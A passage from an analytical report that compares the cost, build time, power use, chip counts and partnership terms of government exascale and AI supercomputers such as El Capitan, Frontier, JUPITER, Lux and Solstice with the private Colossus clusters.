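| Frontier | $650 million | development, test systems, machine, services |
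| Aurora | over $500 million | contract with Intel |
| JUPITER | €500 million (about $576 million) | machine and six years of operation |
| Colossus 1, early 2025 | $7 billion | hardware |
| Colossus 1, early 2025 | $10.5 billion | whole site |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | $35.8 billion | whole site |

At the same rate, Colossus 2's current 1,246 megawatts would cost $47 billion, including $32 billion for hardware. Epoch AI uses one cost per watt for every type of chip, so its dollar figures are power estimates converted into dollars. The accounts of the owner, SpaceX, are firmer evidence of the scale of spending. The company spent $7.72 billion on AI equipment and facilities in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That is more than three times the combined cost of the four public machines.

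### Speed per dollar

Dividing these prices by 16-bit speed gives a surprising result:

El Capitan: $600 million ÷ 45,700 ≈ $13,100 per H100-equivalent

Colossus 1: $7 billion ÷ 200,000 = $35,000 per H100-equivalent

El Capitan delivered 2.7 times as much peak speed per dollar, even though its price includes development and maintenance. JUPITER's purchase contract works out to about $13,400 at the exchange rate Lockwood cites. Frontier is the exception at about $44,000, mostly because its chip is older.

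At Colossus's price, Livermore's $600 million would have bought about 17,000 H100s, little more than a third of what the lab has. Wasteful government purchasing is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

Livermore may have paid less partly because it agreed its price in 2019, before the AI boom. Suppliers may also accept a thin margin on a famous machine, or even a loss, as Intel did on Aurora. JUPITER's low price is harder to explain, because EuroHPC signed that contract in October 2023, when demand for H100s was already high. The company behind Colossus has not published what it paid, so the estimate may be too high, but it would have to be 2.7 times the actual price to erase the difference.

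### From contract to working machine

The table measures the public machines to their first HPL score of at least one exaFLOP/s. Regular scientific use can start later.

| Machine | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | contract, May 2019 | May 2022 | 3 years |
| El Capitan | contract, July 2019 | November 2024 | 5 years 4 months |
| Aurora, first plan | announcement, April 2015 | May 2024 | 9 years 1 month |
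| Aurora, second plan | contract, 2019 | May 2024 | about 5 years |
| JUPITER | contract, October 2023 | November 2025 | 2 years 1 month |
| Colossus 1 | construction, April 2024 | 100,000 chips, September 2024 | 4 months |
| Colossus 1 | construction, April 2024 | 200,000 chips, February 2025 | 10 months |
| Colossus 2 | land clearing, February 2025 | 110,000 GB200s, October 2025 | 8 months |

Aurora had the worst trouble. The original plan was for a $200 million machine of 180 petaFLOP/s, with 50,000 of Intel's "Knights Hill" processors, due at the end of 2018. The Next Platform reports that Argonne instead got a new contract for an exascale machine with GPUs. Intel was to deliver it in 2021, using three kinds of chips from its American factories. Deccan Herald reported in 2020 that a delay in Intel's technology had disrupted the schedule. Aurora passed one exaFLOP/s in May 2024.

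El Capitan was delayed less. In 2019, the Department of Energy expected delivery in late 2022 (*DOE's NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer*). By 2021, the plan was for it to be fully running for unclassified work in September 2023 and for classified work in March 2024. It came online in November 2024, and officials told Salem (2024, *Wrap up*) that it would join the classified network in mid-March 2025, a year later than planned.

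The table exaggerates the private advantage because it times Colossus only from the start of construction. NVIDIA had already designed the H100 and was mass-producing it, while the public contracts paid for part of the development of their machines. Colossus also went into an existing building, an old Electrolux factory. A fairer comparison would time El Capitan from the start of construction too, which *World's fastest supercomputer El Capitan goes online* dates to May 2023. On that basis, El Capitan took 18 months for about 45,000 chips and Colossus took ten months for 200,000, so SpaceXAI was still much faster.

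xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives 122 days for the first 100,000 GPUs and another 92 for the second 100,000, while Epoch AI's dates imply 131 and 168. NVIDIA's often-repeated figure of 19 days, which Lockwood cites, covers only the time from the first rack's arrival to the start of training.

Other companies build more slowly than SpaceXAI. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate of about 15 months for comparable sites built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. JUPITER took 25 months from contract to exascale, which is not very far from that.

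A year's delay matters a great deal because the largest private cluster doubles in size every seven to nine months. With its present chips, El Capitan would have been the largest known AI machine in September 2023. Meta's cluster, the leader in June 2024, was about half its size. By November 2024, Colossus was more than twice as large as El Capitan. Aurora's delay may have had an even larger effect. In 2021, its present chips would have given it five to nine times the 16-bit peak of the largest AI machine then known, depending on their clock speed. Intel could not make those chips in 2021, so the comparison shows the effect of the delay, not a machine Argonne could have had at the time.

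### What an early contract fixes

When Oak Ridge ordered Frontier in 2019, its accelerator did not exist. About $40 million of the development money was for Cray's technology partners, mainly AMD. The contract then set out a sequence of steps:

1. Cray delivers an early test system in 2020.
2. Oak Ridge examines a prototype and decides in late 2020 whether to go ahead.
3. If it does, the two sides agree on the final configuration and speed, based on the technology they expect at delivery.
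4. Cray delivers larger test systems in 2021 and the final machine in 2022.

After the third step, changing the accelerator would have required new circuit boards and rewritten software, so Oak Ridge was committed to its chip before it could buy an H100. A company that orders finished chips a few months ahead can choose the best one available.

Livermore reduced this problem by leaving parts of the design open, which NNSA calls "late binding". It signed the contract for El Capitan in July 2019, but HPE (2020), which had bought Cray, did not announce AMD as the chip supplier until March 2020. The expected speed rose from 1.5 to 2 exaFLOP/s. In July 2020 the two sides changed the contract again to allow a much faster machine at no extra cost. Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan* (2024) gives the machine's final peak speed as 2.79 exaFLOP/s. To get these gains, NNSA delayed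 its final decision on whether to build the machine by 14 months, from December 2020 to February 2022.

A supercomputer contracted early can therefore still open with up-to-date chips. El Capitan's MI300A was about as fast at AI arithmetic as the H100s that SpaceXAI was installing at the time. El Capitan's disadvantage came later, because its chips stay the same throughout the roughly six years that NNSA planned to operate it. Colossus 2 opened with GB200s in October 2025, and Epoch AI believes a cluster of newer GB300s had been added by April 2026.

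### What careful purchasing buys

The laboratories get protection from several risks in return for the slow process. Oak Ridge could cancel Frontier after the prototype, and Livermore had the same right with El Capitan. Both laboratories had early test systems for preparing their programs. The prices were fixed except for memory and storage. If those became more expensive, the laboratory could pay more or take a smaller machine, and Cray estimated that this could change the price by over $100 million.

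Fixed prices also put the supplier's money at risk. Intel lost $300 million on Aurora, but Argonne's scientists still waited years for the machine.

Some of the caution comes from how Congress provides money. When the contracts were signed, the government had funded only about $3 million of Frontier's $548 million and $5 million of El Capitan's $523 million. The rest depended on later budgets, so neither laboratory could have decided to order four times as many chips the next year.

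Public buyers have goals besides speed. The award notice for JUPITER in Tenders Electronic Daily lists weights of 50 for the technical design, 12 for services and 16 for collaboration and added value for the European Union.

NNSA's purchasing has not always been careful. GAO's audit found that NNSA had decided to buy a supercomputer before it compared the alternatives, and that the contractor in charge of the purchase made the comparison itself. GAO's follow-up confirms that NNSA has since had its own staff carry out the study for the next machine, with outside reviewers.

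### Power

Early planning for exascale computing in the United States aimed at one exaFLOP/s from about 20 megawatts. Dividing each machine's power during HPL by its score shows how close they came:

| Machine | Megawatts per exaFLOP/s on HPL |
|---|---|
| JUPITER | 15.8 |
| El Capitan | 16.4 |
| Frontier | 18.2 |
| Aurora | 38.2 |

Frontier and El Capitan met the goal for efficiency. They use more than 20 megawatts in total because they do more than one exaFLOP/s.

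A strict 20-megawatt limit would constrain an AI machine whatever chips it used. At Colossus 2's 840 watts per H100-equivalent, 20 megawatts could power about 24,000 H100-equivalents, one-sixtieth of the number at Colossus 2. Better chips raise this number, but private sites buy them too.

A laboratory also has to plan its electrical supply and cooling years ahead. NNSA predicted in 2021 that El Capitan would need 29.3 megawatts, four times as much as its predecessor, Sierra. El Capitan draws 29.7 megawatts during the HPL benchmark. A laboratory that prepares a building for a machine of about 30 megawatts can't then install a 300-megawatt one.

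Even when enough electricity is available, it is expensive for a science budget. At an assumed €0.15 per kilowatt-hour, JUPITER's 15.8 megawatts would cost about €21 million a year, more than half of what its budget leaves for operation. If Colossus 2 used 70 percent of its IT capacity at that price, its electricity would cost about €1.1 billion a year, excluding cooling, which is more than twice the budget for buying and running JUPITER.

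SpaceXAI got around the limits of the local grid by generating its own power. It put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, which Epoch AI suggests may have been to get approval faster. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports plans to buy another $2.8 billion of turbines over three years, which is more than the four public machines cost.

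This speed has brought legal trouble. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company had run turbines in violation of federal law, and the civil rights organisation NAACP sued over nearly 30 turbines without permits. SpaceX warns investors that a court order or the loss of a permit could harm its AI business. A government laboratory would have trouble justifying the same risk.

Cooling can still limit a site that generates its own power. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1's usable computing power fell temporarily from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, while SpaceXAI was replacing cooling equipment there.

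### Chip count and peak per chip

The gap between two machines is the product of two ratios:

gap = (private chips ÷ public chips) × (private peak per chip ÷ public peak per chip)

For Colossus 1 in March 2025 and El Capitan, in 16-bit arithmetic:

(200,000 ÷ 46,080) × (989 ÷ 980.6) = 4.34 × 1.01 ≈ 4.4

Chip count explains almost all of the gap. Pilz and colleagues' figures imply a slightly larger gap of 4.5 because El Capitan had fewer chips in its first TOP500 entry.

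Because the ratios multiply, logarithms are needed to express each one's share of the gap:

share due to chip count = log(ratio of chips) ÷ log(gap)

The table uses 16-bit peaks throughout, with Aurora at its maximum clock speed. It assumes 580,000 chips for Colossus 2.

| Private site | Public machine | Ratio of chips | Ratio of peak per chip | Gap | Share due to chip count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
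| Colossus 1, March 2025 | El Capitan | 4.3 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 99% |
| Colossus 1, March 2025 | Aurora | 3.1 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 87% |
| Colossus 1, March 2025 | Frontier | 5.2 | 2.6 | 13 | 63% |
| Colossus 2, December 2026 | El Capitan | 12.6 | 2.6 | 32 | 73% |
| Colossus 2, December 2026 | Aurora | 9.1 | 3.0 | 27 | 67% |
| Colossus 2, December 2026 | JUPITER | 24.6 | 2.5 | 63 | 77% |
| Colossus 2, December 2026 | Frontier | 15.1 | 6.6 | 99 | 59% |

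Chip count is the larger factor in every row, but performance per chip matters more now than it did in March 2025, because SpaceXAI has bought a new generation of accelerators while the public machines still use the same ones.

The shares of the gap attributed to chip count are approximate because they depend on how chips are counted and on the precision of the arithmetic. Counting the two GPUs in each Frontier accelerator separately would cut the share for Colossus 1 from 63 percent to 37 without changing the gap. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 is 5.2 times as fast as Frontier's accelerator, which doubles the gap with Colossus 1 to a factor of 27 and makes chip count and speed per chip contribute equally. The number of chips in Colossus 2 is an estimate, but counting only the 440,000 that match the company's filing would lower the share in the comparison with El Capitan only from 73 percent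 to 71.

### What the split cannot separate

The same gap can be divided by money or power instead. For Colossus 1 and El Capitan:

| Resource | How much more Colossus 1 had | Its peak per unit, relative to El Capitan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4.3 times | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| IT power | 7.7 times | 0.57 | 4.4 |
| Hardware spending | 11.7 times | 0.38 | 4.4 |

The effects of these causes can't simply be added together, because a cluster needs money to buy chips and electricity to run them. To build Colossus, Livermore would have needed both $7 billion and more electricity.

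The ratio of peak performance per chip also reflects two causes, because laboratories choose accelerators based on both their scientific needs and when they buy. JUPITER is the best case for separating the two, because it uses the same GPU as Colossus 1. The factor of 2.5 between its chips and those of Colossus 2 therefore comes from the difference in generation. The gap between El Capitan and Colossus 2 probably has the same cause, since El Capitan's chips match the H100.

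Frontier's case is less clear. Its accelerator beat the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so most of the factor of 2.6 by which it trails the H100 is probably due to age. The further loss at 8 bits is due more to design.

### Machines built for another purpose

Defenders of the public machines can argue that these were not built to train the largest possible AI model, which is plainly true of El Capitan. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes its benefit as a tenfold advance in modelling weapons, and by that standard its rank among AI clusters is irrelevant. NNSA estimated that a full, detailed simulation of a weapon would take 259 days on Sierra and 16 to 32 days on El Capitan.

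The reply is weaker for the other machines, because governments advertised them for AI and so invited the comparison. The Department of Energy promised that Frontier would maintain American leadership in artificial intelligence as well as supercomputing. *EuroHPC and Forschungszentrum Jülich in Hosting Agreement for Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (insideHPC, 2022) described plans for JUPITER that included intensive use of AI from the start.

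A scientific purpose also doesn't explain why the machines aren't larger, because the weapons programme could have used a larger one for its own work. According to GAO, weapons designers sometimes made their simulations less detailed because they lacked computing time, and NNSA expected El Capitan to reduce that shortage but not end it.

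## Government machines built with AI chips

Public laboratories are starting to buy the same generation of AI chips as companies, but this alone does not close the gap in computing power. Lux, the newest such machine at Oak Ridge, has about 4,000 current-generation accelerators, equal to some 10,000 H100s, or 0.7 percent of Colossus 2. Solstice, planned for Argonne, is the only announced machine known to have a chip count on the scale of a private cluster. It would equal about 884,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, but it has no published opening date, and it is unclear how much of it government scientists could use.

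### Lux

Lux uses AMD's MI355X, an accelerator designed for AI. Oak Ridge National Laboratory rates the machine at 40 exaFLOP/s in FP4 and 20 in FP8, so under the 8-bit convention

(20 × 10^18) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 10,100 H100-equivalents

Colossus 2 has 146 times as much AI computing power and about 145 times as many chips. The chips in both machines are worth about 2.5 H100s each, so the number of chips accounts for the whole gap. This comparison is more direct than the ones with Frontier or El Capitan, whose chips are older than those at Colossus 2.

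Lux has less than a quarter of El Capitan's AI computing power. This contradicts Oak Ridge's director, Stephen Streiffer, who told Reuters that Lux would provide three times El Capitan's AI performance (SiliconANGLE, 2025). His figure is roughly right per chip, since Lux's MI355X is 2.6 times as fast as El Capitan's MI300A in 8-bit arithmetic. It could also come from dividing Lux's FP4 peak by El Capitan's HPL-MxP score of 16.7 exaFLOP/s, which gives 2.4 but compares a theoretical rate with a measured one.

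Lux came online quickly for a public machine. Oak Ridge announced it in October 2025, and it entered the TOP500 list in 14th place in November 2026, less than 13 months later. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported four days after the list came out that Lux was live. But the original plan was to have it running within six months. At the private sector's recent pace, the largest AI site could nearly double in the extra half-year.

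### The other machines

The table shows the state of the new machines in December 2026. Peak performance is in dense exaFLOP/s, and a dash marks a missing figure. The power figures are estimates. For Rubin machines, they scale up a Supermicro design that uses 3.2 megawatts for 1,152 GPUs, described in Particle News' *NVIDIA unveils Vera Rubin rack-scale platform for FP64 simulation and AI* (2026). For Equinox and Isambard-AI, they use the power per chip of Colossus 2 and JUPITER.

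| Machine | Chips | 8-bit peak | FP64 peak | Megawatts | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | about 4,000 AMD MI355X | 20 | 0.32 | – | November 2026 | operating |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 | 10.8 | 0.36 | 4 | 2025 | operating |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | 50 | 0.40 or 0.01 | 22 | due first half of 2026 | under construction in May |
| Doudna, Berkeley | NVIDIA Rubin, number unknown | – | – | – | users in 2027 | under construction |
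| Mission, Los Alamos | 2,160 NVIDIA Rubin | 38 | 0.07 | 6 | 2027–28 | announced |
| Vision, Los Alamos | 1,296 NVIDIA Rubin | 23 | 0.04 | 4 | 2027–28 | announced |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 NVIDIA Rubin | 1,750 | 3.3 | 280 | – | announced |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X, number unknown | – | – | – | 2028 | announced |
| Alice Recoque, France | AMD MI430X, number unknown | – | – | – | – | suppliers chosen |

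Lux, Isambard-AI, Equinox, Mission and Vision together come to about 71,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5 percent of Colossus 2.

Equinox's schedule has slipped. NVIDIA (2025) expected the machine in the first half of 2026, but was still setting it up in May 2026, according to its *Powering the Next American Century*. Doudna's schedule has slipped too, though less clearly. Berkeley Lab's *DOE Announces New Supercomputer Powered by Dell and NVIDIA* (2025) gave 2026 as its date, while Particle News' *DOE unveils Doudna, an AI-integrated supercomputer at Berkeley Lab* puts the end of construction in late 2026 and the first users in 2027. That leaves little room for delay, because NVIDIA (2026) expected manufacturers to start offering its Rubin systems for research centres only in the last quarter of 2026. In March 2026 the laboratory received a small early system, Cech, on which it can rehearse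 installation and prepare software. Cech has 144 GPUs of the generation before Rubin, according to Berkeley Lab (2026).

Mission will be used for national security work and Vision for open science. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 as the expected years of their full deployment. The chip counts come from TechDefused's *Nvidia pushes agentic AI into supercomputing with Vera Rubin*, which lists 1,298 GPUs and 648 processors for Vision. The GPU count is probably a misprint for 1,296, which would give Vision two GPUs per processor, as in Mission, and fill exactly nine racks of 144 GPUs.

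Europe's purchases are similar in size. Britain's Isambard-AI uses the same chip as JUPITER but has less than a quarter as many. In September 2026, EuroHPC chose the French company Bull for LUMI-AI in Finland, in a contract worth €387 million (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). That sum would buy about 20,000 H100-equivalents at the hardware cost that Epoch AI's rates imply for Colossus 2.

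### How large Solstice would be

In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. Each GPU has the computing power of 2.53 H100s, so together they would have equalled 253,000 H100s, about two-thirds of the computing power of the largest private site at the time. If NVIDIA delivered the same machine today, it would have 17 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2.

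By May 2026 the plan had changed. NVIDIA's vice-president Ian Buck now described Solstice as having 100,000 GPUs of the next generation, Rubin. A Rubin chip has a dense 8-bit peak of 17.5 petaFLOP/s, so

100,000 × 17.5 × 10^15 = 1.75 × 10^21 FLOP/s

(1.75 × 10^21) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 884,000 H100-equivalents

Solstice would have 404,000 under the 16-bit convention, so developers who still train in 16 bits would get less than half the higher figure.

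Buck gave the machine's speed as 5,000 exaflops, or 50 petaFLOP/s per chip, which matches the FP4 rate NVIDIA quotes for running finished models. Lockwood lists a lower FP4 rate of 35 petaFLOP/s for training and assumes that the higher rate depends on sparsity. NVIDIA originally advertised 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox together. According to Verdict, that total covered 110,000 GPUs, or 20 petaFLOP/s each. This is four times the dense 8-bit peak of the Blackwell chips at Colossus 2, because FP4 doubles the rate and sparsity doubles it again.

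Buck added that 5,000 exaflops was five times the TOP500 list combined. The list measures double-precision performance, in which Solstice would have a peak of 3.3 exaFLOP/s, compared with a combined score of about 20 exaFLOP/s for all 500 machines on the list.

A machine that does not exist yet has to face the private sites of the year in which it opens. The table uses Epoch AI's current estimate for Colossus 2 and its projections for later dates:

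| Date | Largest private site | H100-equivalents | Solstice as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 60% |
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1,820,000 | 49% |
| October 2027 | Google's Goodnight | 2,000,000 | 44% |
| January 2028 | Meta's Hyperion | 3,700,000 | 24% |

The last two rows come from a list that Epoch AI published in June 2026. Epoch AI has since cut its projection for another site on that list by more than a third, so Hyperion may be smaller or later than the table assumes. But if the record kept doubling every seven months, the largest site would reach 4.8 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, and Solstice would have 18 percent of that.

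Rubin chips only went on sale in the second half of 2026, so Solstice, which would use 100,000 of them, is unlikely to open before well into 2027. If it opened at the start of 2028, its 24 percent would be close to the 22 percent of Colossus's computing power that El Capitan had in March 2025, so the public sector would still not regain its lead.

Getting enough power could delay it further. It would need an estimated 280 megawatts, which is seven times what Aurora, Argonne's current flagship, draws while running the HPL benchmark, and about the same as Colossus 1 had in early 2025. At Epoch AI's rate of $26 billion per gigawatt, the servers and networks alone would cost around $7 billion, three times the combined price of El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER.

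### Who pays and who gets the time

The government bought Frontier and El Capitan outright and decided who could use them, whereas AMD and the Department of Energy are both investing in Lux, which Oak Ridge runs. Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the government's Genesis Mission, and the other half are for paying users. AMD will use some of that second half for its own development and testing, and will offer a portion to partners of its choice.

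The Genesis Mission's 1.75 million node-hours equal 200 Lux nodes running without a break for a year. Each node has eight accelerators, so this is 1,600 accelerators, or about 4,000 H100-equivalents. If scientists used all of it to train models in 16-bit arithmetic at 33 percent of peak, as the Apertus team did on Alps, they could perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP a year. That is enough to train six models the size of Apertus, and is a twelfth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP assumed earlier for a leading company's run.

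Paying customers must buy at least 175,000 node-hours to use over six months, enough to run 40 nodes for the whole period or 400 nodes for 18 days. Oak Ridge advertises this arrangement as a way to get many GPUs without a long reservation. Ten purchases of the minimum size a year would use up the paid half.

Supporters of these deals point to speed and money. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright argued that "winning the AI race requires new and creative partnerships", as TechInformed's *Energy Department partners with Nvidia and Oracle on AI supercomputer* reports. The record so far supports the point about speed. Lux took under 13 months from announcement to a TOP500 score, while the older American exascale machines took at least three years from their contracts. But Lux is much smaller and uses chips that were already finished, so the partnership may not explain all of the difference. Buck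 also argues that scientists would get the same hardware and software as the major AI companies, so programs and skills would carry over between the two groups.

The main weakness is that outsiders know little about the terms. Lux and its larger successor Discovery belong to a $1 billion partnership, according to Peddie's *Super-duper computer*, but the share of Lux's cost that AMD paid is not known, so it is unclear whether the public got half a machine for half the price. Lockwood understands that AMD buys its time at roughly what it costs Oak Ridge to provide it. If so, AMD gets time on a machine in a government building without paying a commercial mark-up, which is fair only if its investment was large enough. Lockwood also noticed that the cloud company Oracle, which was part of the original Lux announcement, disappeared from descriptions of the project around early 2026.

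The same questions apply to Solstice, which is far larger. When Solstice was still planned as a Blackwell machine, Lockwood wrote that it was unclear who was paying for it, where it would be located and what research it was for. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* calls it the largest AI supercomputer in the department's laboratories, but a company that paid most of the $7 billion cost would presumably want most of the computing time. The laboratory's share matters more than the machine's total computing power. Half the machine would give the laboratory 442,000 H100-equivalents, and even a tenth would give it 88,000, nearly twice as many as El Capitan has.

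Discovery is being bought the older way, according to Electronics360, so Oak Ridge has one machine under way with each purchasing method. The two will be hard to compare because Discovery will not open until 2028.

### What scientists gain and lose

All of these machines support double precision, but their performance at it varies widely. Lux, though labeled an AI machine, scored 0.221 exaFLOP/s on the double-precision benchmark HPL. That is about 55 teraFLOP/s per accelerator, compared with 40 for El Capitan. A physicist could move a simulation from Frontier to Lux, and the only disadvantage would be Lux's smaller size.

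Rubin has half the H100's FP64 peak but much faster memory, so what scientists gain or lose depends on the program. The table compares whole machines with El Capitan:

| Machine | FP64 peak | Total memory speed | 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | 6% | 13% | 22% |
| Equinox | 7% or 0.2% | 33% | 55% |
| Mission | 1.3% | 19% | 42% |
| Solstice | 58% | 900% | 1,940% |

Mission shows this tradeoff most clearly. Its native FP64 peak would be a tiny fraction of El Capitan's, but it would run memory-limited programs at a fifth of El Capitan's speed with a twentieth of the chips. Los Alamos says it wanted this tradeoff, and its chief architect, Galen Shipman, says the lab designed for high memory bandwidth and support for complex applications. Programs that mostly multiply large matrices in double precision would have to rely on emulation, which NVIDIA rates at 200 teraFLOP/s per chip. At that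 rate, Mission would reach 8 percent of El Capitan's native peak.

Solstice would have more than twice as many accelerators as El Capitan but a lower FP64 peak. It would still be better for most simulations limited by memory because of its size.

Equinox has two figures because the announcement says only that it will have 10,000 "Blackwell" chips, which could mean either the B200 or the B300. A machine built with B200s could serve many of Argonne's existing users. The B300 has almost no FP64 hardware, so those users would have to rewrite their programs for it to be of much use in conventional simulation. The exact model therefore matters more to them than the number of chips.

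The Rubin machines may also differ from private clusters in how their chips connect. NVIDIA offers research centres a version called NVL4, in which fast links join only four GPUs, as in El Capitan, rather than the 72 joined in its racks for AI companies.

Discovery and Alice Recoque are designed mainly for double precision. Their MI430X chips have a projected FP64 peak of 288 teraFLOP/s each. A machine that reached 65 percent of its peak would need only about 5,300 of them to score one exaFLOP/s on HPL, whereas Frontier has 38,416 accelerators. Those 5,300 chips would provide about 49 exaFLOP/s in FP4, only slightly more than Lux. The next exascale machines could therefore be excellent for simulation but tiny compared with private AI clusters, unless the laboratories buy many more chips than they need to reach one exaFLOP/s.

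NVIDIA has followed AMD in planning a separate chip for science. *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a version of Rubin that has more than 50,000 general-purpose cores, compared with about 28,000 in the current version, and includes hardware that speeds up work on data with many zeros. NVIDIA plans to ship it in 2028, after Doudna's first users are due to start work.
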